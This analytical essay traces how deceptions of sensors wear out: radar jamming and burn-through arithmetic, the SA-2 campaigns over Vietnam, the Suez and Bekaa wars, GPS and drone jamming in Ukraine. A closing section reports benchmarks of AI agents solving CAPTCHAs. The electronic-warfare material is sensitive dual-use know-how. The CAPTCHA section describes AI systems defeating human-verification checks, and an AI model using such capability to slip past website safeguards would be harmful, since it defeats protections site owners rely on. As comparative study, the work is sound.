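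Each new seeker measured one more property, so each new decoy had to match the aircraft in that property as well as in all the earlier ones. A seeker needs only one reliable difference to tell a decoy from an aircraft. If this continued long enough, a decoy would need the heat, speed and outline of an aircraft, which would make it nearly another aircraft.

Defenders of aircraft have largely turned to another method, directed infrared countermeasures, which point a beam, now usually a laser, at the incoming missile's seeker. *History of the Electro Optical Guided Missiles* describes this method as coming after the imaging seeker, as a way to blind it. The laser does not have to imitate anything, and its light enters the seeker because the seeker has to accept light from the direction of its target. Barone reports that missile designers are already working on logic to resist laser disruption,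 as in the Turkish Sungur. Such logic may overcome the particular flashing patterns that confuse a seeker, but it cannot make a seeker work when its view of the aircraft is blocked.

### The jamming that no radar design removes

The weakness in radar that has outlasted every repair comes from the distances the signals travel. The argument takes a few steps of arithmetic.

A radar transmits with power Pt. If it radiated equally in all directions, that power would be spread over a sphere of area 4πR² by the time it reached an aircraft at distance R. The antenna concentrates the power toward the aircraft by a factor Gt, the antenna gain, so each square meter at the aircraft receives PtGt/4πR². The aircraft's echo area σ, which engineers call its radar cross section, expresses how much of this the aircraft sends back. It is the area that would have to catch the power and scatter it equally in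 all directions to produce the same echo. The echo then spreads out over a second sphere on its way back, so its strength at the radar is

S = PtGtσ / (4πR²)²

A jammer on the aircraft transmits with power Pj, counting only the part that falls in the narrow band of frequencies the radar's receiver accepts. Its antenna concentrates this toward the radar by a factor Gj. The jamming travels one way only, so its strength at the radar is

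J = PjGj / 4πR²

The radar's antenna collects both signals in the same proportion, because they come from the same direction. Dividing one by the other gives the ratio of jamming to echo:

J/S = 4πR²·PjGj / (Pt·Gt·σ)

The ratio rises with the square of the distance. Let k be the smallest ratio at which the jamming still hides the echo. Setting J/S equal to k and solving for R gives the burn-through range, inside which the radar can detect the aircraft despite the jamming:

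R = √(k·Pt·Gt·σ / 4π·PjGj)

Suppose a radar transmits 100 kilowatts with an antenna gain of 10,000 at an aircraft with an echo area of 5 square meters. The aircraft's jammer puts 10 watts into the radar's band with no antenna gain, so Gj is 1. Jamming as strong as the echo is enough to hide the echo, so k is also 1. The burn-through range is √(5,000,000,000 / 126), or about 6.3 kilometers. The table shows how this range changes when only one quantity changes.

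| Change | Burn-through range |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3 km |
| Four times the radar power | 12.6 km |
| A hundredth of the echo area | 0.63 km |
| Ten times the jamming power in the band | 2.0 km |
| Radar needs 100 times as much jamming to hide the echo | 63 km |

Signal processing can produce the large gain in the last row. A radar that adds up the echoes of 100 pulses can detect an echo up to 100 times weaker relative to the noise than it could with one pulse. The burn-through range also varies during a flight, because an aircraft's echo area depends on which side faces the radar. The Federation of American Scientists chapter gives a thousandfold range for the echo area of an aircraft or ship, which changes the burn-through range by a factor of about 32.

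Changing frequency is another strong repair. If a jammer's operator knows roughly which frequency the radar is using, the jammer can put 1,000 watts into a band 10 megahertz wide. If the radar hops unpredictably over 100 megahertz, the jammer has to spread the same power across all 100. For a receiver that accepts 1 megahertz, this cuts the jamming in its band from 100 watts to 10, and the burn-through range in the example grows from 2.0 kilometers to 6.3.

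All these repairs change the size of the burn-through range, and none makes it infinite. The receiver has to be open at the frequency and in the direction of the echo, and a signal that arrives at that frequency from that direction gets in too. However good the processing and however powerful the transmitter, the ratio keeps growing with distance, so beyond some range even a weak jammer hides the aircraft. At any given range a sufficiently strong jammer will do the same. (A radar's reach is finite anyway, so a very weak jammer may matter only at distances where the radar could not detect the aircraft in the first place.)

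The two sides can change how much power and equipment effective jamming takes. If the radar's power goes up four times, the jammer's has to go up four times to restore the old burn-through range. A ground radar has the advantage in this contest because an aircraft can carry only so much weight. Reducing the echo helps the aircraft without extra power, but the materials can be too heavy. One absorbing coating in the Federation of American Scientists chapter turned 95 percent of the radar's energy into heat, which would cut the range in the example to 1.4 kilometers, but it weighed 24.9 kilograms per square meter, too much for an aircraft. The jamming noise also gives away the jammer's direction, and some missiles can home on it. According to the chapter, counter-countermeasures are meant to make effective jamming prohibitively expensive, which is a more modest aim than making it impossible.

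A radar can overcome a weak jammer once the aircraft is close enough, but a heat-seeking missile does not gain this advantage as it approaches. The aircraft's heat and the jammer's light both travel one way, so they grow stronger in roughly the same proportion as the missile gets closer. A laser that overwhelms the missile's seeker at five kilometers therefore still overwhelms it at one.

### Telling a flaw from a dependence

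A weakness in an observer is a repairable flaw if at least one design without it does the same task just as well when nobody is interfering. It is an unavoidable dependence if every design that can do the task has it. Conical scan's reliance on the changing strength of successive pulses is a repairable flaw, because monopulse finds direction without it. A radar's need to receive signals at the frequency of its own echo is an unavoidable dependence, because a radar that stopped receiving them would detect nothing.

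Most countermeasures rely on several properties of the observer, and removing any one of those properties defeats them. The 1955 repeater worked only against a radar that received signals from the aircraft's direction and found the aircraft's bearing from their rise and fall. Once radars stopped finding bearings that way, the repeater no longer worked, even though they still received its signals. A flare works only against a seeker that detects infrared light, which every heat-seeker does, and follows the brightest source, which later ones no longer do. Plain noise requires almost nothing of the radar except that it receive signals.

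That durability takes more power, because a noise jammer has to transmit continuously. The laboratory's repeater sent only short pulses, and the version for small aircraft was to weigh about 50 pounds. The repeater saved power by relying on more features of the radar, any of which the observer might change.

The answer also depends on how broadly one describes the task. A radar has to listen for an echo, but an air defense system does not, because it could use heat-seeking missiles or human eyes. The German Wild Boar pilots escaped Window by relying on their eyes. Changing sensors still replaces one dependence with another. A heat-seeking missile needs no echo, but it has to accept infrared light, which cloud can block.

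An unavoidable dependence guarantees only that a countermeasure can have some effect, given enough resources. In the worked example, gun and missile crews depend equally on the radar echo, but the jammer's usefulness varies with the weapon's range. If the missiles reach 30 kilometers, the jammer hides the aircraft over most of that distance. If the only weapon is a gun with a range of four kilometers, the radar still finds the aircraft before the gun could hit it, so the jammer does little to protect it.

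### Repairs that take something away

Some weaknesses fit neither definition because the observer can remove them only by doing its task less well. Many tracking radars process only echoes from near the target's expected range. A jammer can first return the pulse at once and more strongly than the real echo, then delay it a little more each time, so that the radar follows the false echo away from the aircraft. According to the Federation of American Scientists chapter, a simple remedy is for an operator to take over, since a person can see the false pulse separating from the real one on the screen. But manual tracking is less smooth than automatic tracking, so the missiles miss by more and the jammer still gives the aircraft some protection.

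Automatic detectors have a similar problem with noise. A detector reports a target when the signal crosses a threshold, and jamming can push so many false signals over it that the radar becomes unusable. Receivers can raise the threshold automatically to hold the number of false alarms constant, but then weak echoes from real aircraft also fall below it. In severe jamming, according to the chapter, the result can be much the same as switching the receiver off, leaving the operator with a clear screen that doesn't show the aircraft. A search radar may still be useful if it misses only the most distant aircraft, but a fire-control radar has to detect the aircraft in front of it.

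### Flying across the beam

A Doppler radar can track an aircraft inside a chaff cloud only if the aircraft is moving toward or away from the radar. If it flies straight across the beam, its distance from the radar is not changing at that moment, so its Doppler shift is close to zero and the filter that removes the chaff also removes the aircraft.

The gap is small but usable. Suppose the filter rejects anything approaching or receding at less than 25 meters a second. The radar then loses an aircraft flying at 250 meters a second whenever the aircraft's course is within about six degrees of perpendicular to the beam. If the aircraft flies a straight line that passes 30 kilometers from the radar, it stays hidden for about 24 seconds. It could stay hidden longer by circling the radar, but then it would never get any closer.

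Doppler radars have another, similar gap that is much easier to close. A pulsed radar samples the echo only when a pulse returns, so a target that moves a whole number of half wavelengths between pulses looks stationary to the filter. At a wavelength of 10 centimeters and 1,000 pulses a second, these blind speeds are multiples of 50 meters a second, so an aircraft approaching at 200 meters a second disappears. At 1,100 pulses a second, they are multiples of 55 meters a second, and the same aircraft is visible again. *Range-Doppler Coupled Moving Target Indicator (MTI) Analysis and Assessment* describes switching between slightly different pulse rates as the usual solution. This does not help against an aircraft flying across the beam, because it is not getting closer to the radar, whatever the pulse rate.

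A single Doppler radar that tells aircraft from chaff by their speed toward it therefore cannot avoid the crossing gap. A second radar elsewhere, connected to the first, can remove the gap, because an aircraft flying across one beam will usually be moving along the other. Someone who depends on the gap needs to know whether they face one radar or a network.

### Repairs that are possible but too expensive

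A repairable design flaw can remain for decades in equipment already in use. Monopulse removed the weakness in conical scan, but a country with thousands of older radars still had to replace them. In 1987, 15 years after the raids on Hanoi, Air & Space Forces Magazine counted about 350 sites still operating the SA-2, although its makers had upgraded it several times. An Air Force general it interviewed rated the Soviet systems of the 1960s and early 1970s "poor to fair" but pointed out how many there were. Chaff likewise still works against radars that lack Doppler processing to filter it out.

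The flaw in these cases can be repaired, but it remains because the repair costs too much. The cases therefore fail the cost condition in the second premise of the argument that defenses wear out. A deceiver who exploits such a flaw depends on the other side's budget, and the countermeasure will fail battery by battery as replacements arrive. The replacements will, however, still have dependences like the need to detect an echo.

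Cost can also hold back the deceiver. When monopulse radars degraded the angle deception that American aircraft had relied on, new jamming methods were almost fully developed, but the Air Force judged that a purely technical answer would be too expensive for its large tactical fleet. It planned to add the new devices where it could and to exploit weaknesses elsewhere in the Soviet air defenses. Monopulse tracking mattered only once a battery was following an aircraft and guiding a missile. Before that, the defenders still had to detect the aircraft, pass the information through a command network and choose a target, and a failure at any of these steps could save the aircraft.

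Flares can remain useful against attackers who still have older heat-seeking missiles. Aviation Today's *Countering MANPADS* (2012), on shoulder-fired missiles, reported that decoys could still often lure the older seekers, and that insurgent groups had so far been found only with the first two generations. A transport crew flying over such a group could rely on flares that a newer seeker would reject, as long as nobody supplied the group with better missiles.

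## How fast the repair comes: from Vietnam to Ukraine

Flares still work against insurgents with old missiles because those insurgents cannot get better ones. A well-supplied opponent eventually will, and the defender then needs to have a new countermeasure ready in time. The third premise of the argument for erosion is that the repair comes first. Since 1965, armed forces have taken anywhere from a day to nine years to repair their sensors and weapons, and some did not finish in time.

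### Missiles and jamming pods over North Vietnam

On July 24, 1965, a Soviet-built SA-2 missile shot down an American F-4 fighter over North Vietnam and damaged the three others in its flight. Bernard Nalty's official history, *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, describes the missile's guidance system. A radar called Fan Song scanned the sky with two antennas, one sweeping sideways and the other up and down. It tracked the aircraft by its echo and the missile by a radio beacon in the missile's tail. A computer on the ground compared the two positions and radioed steering commands to the missile. A jammer could hide the aircraft's echo, the missile's beacon, or both.

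The crews needed more missiles for each success as the war went on. The table's ratios for 1965 to 1968 come from Kenneth Werrell's *Archie to SAM* (2005), a history of ground-based air defense. The 1972 ratio comes from the counts in *Electronic Warfare in Vietnam* (1987) by John Dickson, an American colonel.

| Year | SA-2s fired per aircraft lost | American measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 18 | evasive turns, jamming from separate aircraft |
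| 1966 | 35 | missiles that home on radar signals |
| 1967 | 57 | jamming pods flown in formation |
| 1968 | 107 | bombing of the far north ends in spring |
| 1972 | 87 | pods, dense chaff, better support jammers |

The 1968 figure is based on three lost aircraft, and a fourth loss would have lowered it to about 80. Werrell's totals for the two bombing campaigns of 1972 give about 60 and 71 missiles per aircraft lost, so the missile crews may have regained more of their effectiveness than Dickson's count suggests.

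The ratio had already doubled before the jamming pods arrived. Soviet engineers had designed the SA-2 to hit bombers flying high and straight, but in Vietnam it mostly faced fighters. A pilot who saw the missile coming could dive toward it and then pull up too sharply for it to follow. Radar receivers in the cockpit warned him when to look. The maneuver required no new equipment beyond the receiver, and it spread quickly among pilots.

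At first, separate aircraft did the jamming, chiefly the EB-66, a converted bomber that accompanied the strike force. It was too slow to survive near the missiles, and by August 1965 it had to withdraw and jam from a distance. The North Vietnamese then moved missile batteries forward to push it back farther. A jammer that retreats from 30 kilometers to 120 delivers a sixteenth as much power.

The Air Force also attacked the radars with the Shrike, a missile that homed on their signals. The radar crews learned to share the work among several radars, and sometimes to switch one on just long enough to draw a Shrike. By Werrell's figures, the share of Shrikes that destroyed a radar fell from 28 percent in 1966 to 18 percent in the first three months of 1967. Nalty reports a much lower rate from the Air Force unit that analyzed electronic warfare, one destructive hit in 20. But a radar that was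 switched off could not guide missiles, so a Shrike that missed could still protect the bombers.

The pods, jammers in containers hung under fighters, were slower to arrive. An early version, tried in 1965, vibrated in flight and went back to the United States for redesign. On August 16, 1965, the Air Force command in Vietnam urgently asked for a pod that worked, and fighters first flew with one in combat in January 1967. Dickson contrasts these 17 months with the three to five years the military normally took to buy new equipment.

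Pilots had to fly in formation to get the benefit. A single noise jammer appears on the radar screen as a bright streak in the jammer's direction, and a crew can fire along the streak without knowing the distance. When several aircraft with pods fly a few hundred meters apart, their streaks merge, and the crew cannot tell the direction of any one aircraft. Adequate protection required at least four aircraft, and 16 gave excellent protection.

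In the first nine months of 1967, the Air Force lost five pod-carrying aircraft in the most heavily defended area, around Hanoi. The Navy, which had not adopted the pods, lost about 20. The share of Air Force losses there caused by missiles fell from half the year before to about 16 percent, while the Navy's share remained at half. The two services used different aircraft and tactics, so the pods may not explain the whole difference. A comparison within the Air Force also suggests that noise jamming helped. Two types of reconnaissance aircraft flew together over the same targets, one with noise jammers and the other with a device that sent back false echoes. In June 1967, missile crews aimed 72 percent of their shots at the type without noise jammers.

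The tight formations flown with the pods were easier for enemy fighters to attack, and bombing from higher up was less accurate. Within the year, the missile crews also found two partial ways around the jamming. They could fire along the jamming streak, which gave direction but no distance, or aim by eye through an optical sight, which was immune to radar jamming but useless in cloud.

Officers disagreed widely about how much electronic countermeasures helped. Werrell cites an Air Force officer who estimated that they cut American losses by 25 percent and a Navy officer who put the cut at 80 percent. For every 100 aircraft the Americans actually lost, they would have lost about 133 without the countermeasures by the first estimate and 500 by the second.

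The officers may have been counting different things. Missiles accounted for only 19 percent of the aircraft lost over North Vietnam, and guns for 72 percent. But fear of the missiles had driven aircraft down to where the guns could reach them, and the pods let them climb back to between 10,000 and 17,000 feet, above the light and medium guns. An officer who counted only the missiles that missed would credit the pods with much less than one who also counted the gunfire that aircraft avoided. Carlo Kopp's *Surface to Air Missile Effectiveness in Past Conflicts* (2010) argues that the missiles' indirect effects should count too, since they also tied up a large share of American sorties in protecting the bombers. In the bombing of April to October 1972, only about a quarter of the Air Force's sorties attacked a target.

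### Two models of bomber over Hanoi

During the eleven nights of B-52 raids on Hanoi and Haiphong in December 1972, missile crews faced two models of the bomber, the B-52D and the B-52G. According to Werrell, about 10 percent of the missiles fired at the G hit it, against 3 percent for the D. If an SA-2 battery fired one missile from each of its six launchers at a single bomber, and each missile's chance of hitting was independent of the others, the chance of at least one hit would have been 47 percent for a G and 17 percent for a D.

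The two models carried different jammers. Nalty records that 41 of the 98 Gs still had an older, weaker transmitter for use against Fan Song, while the other Gs and all the Ds had a newer one. Missiles brought down six Gs and three Ds on the first three nights, and five of the six Gs had the older transmitter. Werrell's loss rates for those nights imply about 190 flights by Ds and 120 by Gs. If Gs with old and new transmitters flew equally often, the losses divide like this:

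| Bomber, first three nights | Flights (approx.) | Lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-52D | 190 | 3 | 1.6% |
| B-52G, newer jammer | 70 | 1 | 1.4% |
| B-52G, older jammer | 50 | 5 | 10% |

On these figures, the older jammer accounts for nearly all of the gap in losses, because Gs with the newer one did about as well as Ds. That match is less exact than it looks, since one more loss among the Gs with the newer jammer would have doubled their loss rate. Still, if the type of jammer had made no difference, the chance that at least five of the six lost Gs would be among the 41 with the older one is only about one in 20. After the third night, the Air Force kept those 41 bombers away from the most heavily defended targets.

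Three B-52Ds also fell, so the transmitters were not the only problem. Every B-52 turned sharply away after dropping its bombs, and the steep bank pointed its jamming away from the missile sites. North Vietnamese missile crews already knew this. On November 22, a Fan Song crew near the city of Vinh tracked a B-52 by its jamming and let it reach its target. When the bomber began to turn, the crew transmitted briefly, then fired the missiles that destroyed it. American planners knew that the turn weakened the jamming but judged that a quick escape mattered more. A crewman recalled that on the first night the missile crews seemed "a little confused" until the bombers turned.

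The Americans lost no B-52s on the second night, which seemed to confirm the plan, but on the third night missiles brought down six. Planners had expected chaff to protect 27 groups, most of the bombers that night, but the wind blew gaps in it. Only four of those groups were inside the chaff when they released their bombs and turned, and all six lost bombers were well outside it.

The Air Force changed its orders within a day. For the fourth night it told most of the bombers to avoid sharp turns, packed them closer together and moved some jamming from the radar to the missile's beacon. The formal analysis of the first night arrived only on December 23, after four more raids. It confirmed that all three bombers lost on the first night were in groups that were not jamming the beacon.

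Losses then fell, but Nalty's counts do not quite support his conclusion that the missiles quickly became less effective. The North Vietnamese fired 567 missiles on the first three nights and destroyed nine B-52s, or one for every 63 missiles. On the other eight nights they fired 315 and destroyed six, or one for every 53. Each missile was about as dangerous as before, but the North Vietnamese had fewer to fire because the bombing and the mining of the ports had cut off resupply. The new tactics may still have helped if the missile crews were holding their fire for better shots.

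All these rates depend on how many missiles the North Vietnamese fired. Werrell gives 1,285 for the whole campaign and Nalty 882, while *Eleven Days of Christmas Over Hanoi*, an article by MiGFlug, a company that sells fighter jet flights, cites a Vietnamese figure of 266. These totals imply 86, 59 and 18 missiles for each B-52 destroyed. At 18, the missile crews would have matched their 1965 success rate, though American observers may have overcounted launches that year too. The comparison between B-52Ds and B-52Gs is safer, as long as observers overcounted about equally for both.

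### New frequencies over the Suez Canal

In early 1970 Israel and Egypt were fighting an air war along the Suez Canal. Israel received American jamming pods in January, and by Werrell's account it had largely neutralized Egypt's air defenses within three months. The Soviet Union sent Egypt more missiles, including the newer SA-3, along with Soviet crews. At the end of June, missiles shot down three Israeli aircraft within a week.

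That July, Time reported that Israeli technicians thought this happened because the new SA-2s used frequencies their jammers did not cover. The pilots had wrongly assumed that the jammers would divert the missiles, so they took evasive action too late. A jammer on the wrong frequency can therefore be worse than no jammer if the pilot trusts it.

Other accounts make the retuning less certain. JTA's *Israeli Jet Downed Third in Six Days* quotes Israeli military sources who denied that any improved SA-2 existed, though they had good reason to hide a gap in their jamming. *Airpower in 20th Century* credits Russian-manned sites with destroying five Israeli Phantoms in July and August, and Kopp attributes five Israeli losses to the SA-3. Different missiles and more skilled crews could have caused these losses without any change to the SA-2.

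The Americans responded by sending more jammers. According to David Korn's chapter *Electronic Summer*, technicians flew in with the equipment and assured the pilots that it would protect them. On July 18 the Israelis attacked in the tight, high formation that had worked over Hanoi. Weapons and Warfare reports that one missile killed the commander of a Phantom squadron and another hit a second aircraft. The formation hides aircraft only from the sites the pods jam, and only if the pods transmit on the frequencies the missile system uses.

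Three years later Egypt and Syria had the SA-6, a mobile missile on a tank chassis whose radar used frequencies that Israel's jammers did not cover. Western observers had seen the missile in 1967, but no air force had fought against it. Egypt and Syria also attacked by surprise on October 6, 1973, so the Israeli air force had to support ground troops before it had dealt with the missiles.

Doyle's *The Yom Kippur War and the Shaping of the USAF* reports that on October 7 the Israelis sent Phantoms against the Syrian missile sites without up-to-date positions for the mobile SA-6s. They destroyed one battery and lost six aircraft, with ten more badly damaged. By the end of that day they had lost 14 aircraft in 272 strike flights over the Golan Heights, a loss rate of about 5 percent.

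Israel could not build a new jammer during a war of under three weeks. Its pilots improvised with chaff packed into their speed brakes, steep dives onto the missile sites and spotters in helicopters who called out launches. The largest change came from the army, whose tanks crossed the Suez Canal on October 16 and began to overrun the batteries, destroying SA-6s that the air force would otherwise have had to jam. From then until the war ended, the air force lost four aircraft in 2,261 strike flights on that front, or less than 0.2 percent.

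Israel had an electronic answer ready by June 1982, when it attacked Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. It sent in drones as decoys, and the Syrian crews switched on their radars to track them. Other aircraft measured the radars' positions and frequencies and sent the data at once to the strike force, which tuned its jammers to match and fired missiles that homed in on the radar signals. In 1970 and 1973 Israel had set its jammers in advance for the frequencies it expected. Kopp writes that the first attack destroyed 17 of the 19 batteries. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002) puts the total at all 19, with no Israeli losses.

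The Syrians made this easier by leaving their mobile missiles in the same places for months and lighting smoke screens that made the sites more visible. Serbian crews used missiles of similar age against NATO in 1999 but moved often and transmitted little. NATO fired 743 radar-homing missiles at Serbian radars but did little damage, and one Serbian battery shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft. The Syrians could have done most of what protected the Serbs without new equipment, but they had not trained their crews to do it.

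### Satellite-guided shells in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the side under fire often deceives the attacker's weapon. The Excalibur artillery shell steers itself by GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometers up, so their signals are extremely weak at the ground. In round figures, if a satellite transmits with 500 watts of effective power and a jammer 30 kilometers from the shell transmits with 10 watts, the jammer's signal is about 9,000 times as strong at the shell. A receiver can reject much of this because it knows the coded pattern of the real signal, but a more powerful or closer jammer will overcome that advantage. The other method is spoofing, in which a transmitter imitates the satellites and gives the shell a false position.

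Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, gave the best-known figures in a statement to Congress that appears to be from March 2024, though some accounts date it to 2023. Isegoria's blog post *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes him as writing that Excalibur hit its target 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6 percent six weeks later, after Russia adapted its jamming. With that drop, a gun crew went from needing between one and two shells per hit, on average, to needing about 17.

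Patt's six-week figure is hard to reconcile with other data. Kyiv Post summarized a New York Times report on nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells that Ukraine fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate was still 55 percent in January 2023, although Ukraine had been using the shell since the previous year. The rate could not have been that high if accuracy had collapsed everywhere within six weeks of first use. Patt's figures may describe one part of the front, or a period that began later. Accuracy fell sharply in both accounts, and The Washington Post reported from confidential Ukrainian assessments that Kyiv stopped using some Western guided munitions as a result.

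Patt also wrote that a new weapon's peak lasts only "about 2 weeks before countermeasures emerge". Here the deceiver adapted faster, because the Russians only had to adjust or move jammers, while the makers of Excalibur had to alter a sealed shell on the other side of the Atlantic. The repair came too slowly for the Ukrainians, so the third premise failed and the jamming remained useful. A GPS-guided weapon can fall back on motion sensors that track its turns and accelerations. Jammers can't affect these sensors, but the sensors' errors grow during the flight.

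### Drones that keep the radio link and drones that do without it

Small attack drones depend on a two-way radio link. The pilot sends steering commands, and the drone sends back pictures from its camera. A jammer near the target can drown out the commands when the drone comes close.

The distances work against the drone, unlike a radar, which can see through an aircraft's jamming once the aircraft is near enough. As the drone flies toward its target it gets farther from its pilot and closer to the jammer. Let the pilot's transmitter have power P at distance D from the drone, and the jammer power Pj at distance d. With similar antennas, the ratio of jamming to command signal at the drone is

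J/S = (Pj / P) · (D / d)²

Suppose the pilot transmits 1 watt from 10 kilometers away, the jammer puts 10 watts into the same band, and the receiver works until the jamming is 1,000 times as strong as the commands. The link then fails when the drone is one kilometer from the jammer, a distance it covers in 36 seconds at 100 kilometers an hour.

Drone makers can repair the link by moving it to a frequency that the jammers do not cover, or by having it hop among many frequencies, as radars do. In the example, if the jamming is spread over a band 100 times as wide, the link fails only within 100 meters of the jammer. Changing frequency can be as simple as fitting a different radio module, and makers on both sides have done it repeatedly. The other side can also retune its jammers, so each change helps only temporarily. The drone still has to receive commands by radio, so a strong enough signal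 on the right frequency will block them.

Fiber-optic drones replace the radio link with a thin glass fiber that unreels behind the drone and carries commands and pictures. Radio jammers have no effect on these drones, and radio receivers cannot detect them. Russian units began using them widely in 2024, and Ukrainian makers followed.

The fiber limits the drone. Ten kilometers of ordinary coated fiber weighs about 0.7 kilograms, not counting the spool, and that weight reduces the explosives or battery the drone can carry. The drone cannot fly farther than its fiber reaches. The fiber can also snag on trees or break, and it leaves a trail that may lead back toward the pilot. Jammers therefore still limit the drones they cannot jam, because those drones carry fiber to avoid jamming. They also still stop the cheaper radio drones.

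Machine-vision guidance replaces radio control only for the last stretch of the flight. The pilot flies by radio until the target is in view, then marks it on the screen. Software on the drone follows the target in the camera's picture and steers toward it, so the drone can still hit the target if it loses the link.

How much this helps depends on how far from the target the jamming begins. In an image 640 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, a vehicle three meters wide spans about one pixel at a kilometer and ten pixels at 100 meters. If the link fails at a kilometer, the software has almost nothing to follow. If a better radio holds the link until 100 meters, the software has a usable picture for the last few seconds. A better radio link therefore works best combined with software that can finish the attack without it. A sharper camera or a narrower view can extend the distance,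 though a narrow view makes it harder for the pilot to find the target. The drone also needs light, clear air and an unobstructed view, and its software can be fooled in ways a radio cannot.

SA-2 crews made the same trade in 1967 when they used optical sights, which let them escape jamming but left them unable to aim through cloud. Retuning keeps the old way of sensing and leaves it open to the next jammer. Abandoning the channel ends jamming on it, but imposes a permanent limit without any work by the enemy.

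### What sets the speed

These contests differ greatly in how long one side took to answer the other.

| Problem | Answer | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| SA-2s against American fighters, 1965 | new jamming pods | 17 months from request to combat |
| Six B-52s lost in one night, 1972 | new orders on turns, spacing and jamming | 1 day |
| SA-6s against Israeli jets, 1973 | ground attack on missile sites | 10 days |
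| SA-6s and other missiles, 1973 | drones, live frequency measurement, homing missiles | under 9 years |
| Excalibur shells in Ukraine | Russian jamming | about 6 weeks, by Patt's figures |

Changing orders is fastest, since people only have to agree on what to do. Retuning equipment comes next, if its makers designed it to be adjustable. New hardware is slowest. The B-52 raids show the difference within a single campaign. The missile crews had begun to use a radar on a frequency band that American equipment could neither warn of nor jam properly. The Americans responded with a jammer meant for enemy fighters' radars, but the version of the Shrike suited to the new band reached them only on December 27, two nights before the raids ended.

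A quick change also depends on knowing what went wrong. In 1966, Air Force headquarters could not find reliable data on whether its jamming worked, and in March 1967 it set up a group to analyze missions. The group used intercepted North Vietnamese signals, but secrecy rules kept it from telling commanders the basis for its conclusions. A drone pilot in Ukraine sees the problem directly when the picture breaks up or the drone stops responding. An artillery crew sees only that a shell missed, which can also happen because the target's position was wrong or the shell was faulty. That doubt may help the jamming of shells last, as it helped the less obvious measures of 1940 and 1944.

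Once someone has found a repair, how far it reaches depends on the size of the old stock. The first order for the new American pods was for 203, and there were not enough for raids on Hanoi until six months after the first deliveries. Five years later the Air Force had a better jammer for its B-52s but had not yet fitted it to 41 of them. Guided shells sit in storage for years with the receivers they were built with. An attack drone usually flies once, so a unit that uses up its drones in a few weeks has no old ones left to modify, and the next delivery can have a different radio.

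## Whether better AI models lose their flaws

The AI model inside a hacking program is even easier to replace than the radio in a drone, because the operator only has to connect the program to a newer model. A defense that fooled the old model may then suddenly stop working.

A model can lose a flaw in two ways. General progress may remove it, even if nobody has noticed it, because a model that sees and reasons better tends to make fewer mistakes of many kinds. The flaw may also be trained away by showing the model many examples of the trick that exploits it, along with the right response, but this happens only if someone knows about the flaw and cares enough to fix it.

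### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes its purpose as economic, because a task that is easy for people but hard for software makes it more expensive to register accounts or copy pages at machine speed. In this case, the website is the deceiver and the program is the observer.

The first CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters, and websites moved to pictures as text-reading software improved. By 2026, the letters offered no protection against leading models. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents on ten kinds of CAPTCHA, and four solved every text puzzle. One of those four, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged only 35 percent across all ten kinds.

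Picture puzzles, such as Google's reCAPTCHA v2, ask the visitor to click every square that contains a bus or a bicycle. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, trace how programs got better at solving them. In 2016 Sivakorn and colleagues solved 71 percent of these puzzles using image-labeling services. Hossen and colleagues later reached 83 percent with an object detector, taking about 20 seconds per puzzle. In 2024 Plesner and colleagues trained a detector on 14,000 reCAPTCHA images. It solved nearly all the puzzles that asked for the 13 kinds of object it was trained to recognize, but it could not handle any other kind. The next year Teoh and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general model, without special training and solved 68 percent at about 2.4 cents each.

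Dedicated training produced the specialized detectors, and general progress produced a model that could attempt any puzzle. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared the two more directly in *CaptchaArena*. They built 50,000 puzzles of 20 kinds and tested models on 4,000 of them. A small open model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) solved 11.4 percent, and larger models from the same family, with 27 and 35 billion, did no better. Training the small model on 12,000 puzzles raised its score to 70.5 percent. Further training that rewarded it for solving puzzles raised the score to 71.7 percent, compared with 94.1 percent for people.

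The small model had failed mostly because it did not submit its answers, though its failures looked like an inability to see the puzzles. It scored 56.6 percent on the four kinds of puzzle that submit automatically and almost nothing on the 16 that require clicking a submit button. A website that relied on this weakness would have lost its protection as soon as someone taught the model to click the button.

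The training did not remove every weakness. With five tries at each puzzle, the trained model solved 86 percent. If its failures had been random, it would have solved 99.8 percent, so some puzzles must be consistently hard for it. Four of the 20 kinds of puzzle account for three-fifths of the gap between the model and people.

Other training projects found similar gains. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), training raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 39 to 84 percent, and the solver in *CaptchaMind* (2026) passed 71 percent of real-world CAPTCHAs. Leading general models reached similar scores without these datasets. Three commercial models scored between 49 and 69 percent on Zhang and colleagues' puzzles, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90 percent across the ten kinds of puzzle in Song and colleagues' test. A year earlier, in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), people solved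 93 percent of the puzzles and every AI model scored far lower.

Newer checks look at how the visitor behaves as well as the answer. Song and colleagues repeated eight kinds of puzzle, this time requiring clicks and drags that fit how a person would solve them. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88 percent to 24, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 71 to 45. These checks were the strongest in the test, but they exploit a flaw that can be fixed, since a program can learn to move a cursor more like a person. Plesner's solver already drew curved mouse paths, switched network addresses and carried browser cookies.

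In September 2026 a CAPTCHA could still defeat a model so capable that its developer restricts access to it. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, relays an episode from an Anthropic incident report in which this Claude model tried to pick the odd shape out of a set and kept going over the same images until the puzzle expired. But CAPTCHA designers have little room left, because every new puzzle must still be easy for people. Shim (2026), in *AI Passes 'Human Verification' Too*, a Korean news report, describes an AI finishing a 48-stage game made of CAPTCHAs. Shim expects websites to stop trying to block robots and instead check what an AI agent has permission to do, which would not depend on how well the agent can interpret images.

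### Cloaked pictures

A family of privacy tools fails because someone who posts a photograph cannot change the copies that others have already made, whereas a website can change its puzzles every day.

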